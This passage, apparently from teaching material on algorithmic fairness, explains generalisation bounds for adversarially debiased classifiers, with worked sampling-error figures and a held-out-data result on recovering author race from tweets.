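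Adversarial training targets the first term on the right. R₀ and R₁ are the Rademacher complexities for the two groups, which measure how well the family's errors could match random coin flips. A richer family has higher complexities, so it can equalise the samples without equalising the populations. The last term is pure sampling error. With δ = 0.05, it is 0.11 for 1,000 people and 0.016 for the 45,222 people in Adult.

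If the groups differ in size, each contributes a sampling error of √(log(1/δ)/(2n_z)), where n_z is the number of people in group z. In a dataset of 950 men and 50 women, the men contribute 0.04 and the women 0.17, so collecting data on more men would hardly improve the guarantee.

Large neural networks can fit random labels almost perfectly, so the bound is too loose to be useful for them. A separate test set avoids this problem because the classifier no longer changes, leaving only sampling error. Elazar and Goldberg found that results can differ between old and new data. On 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, a new discriminator identified the author's race 59.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% on the original test tweets.
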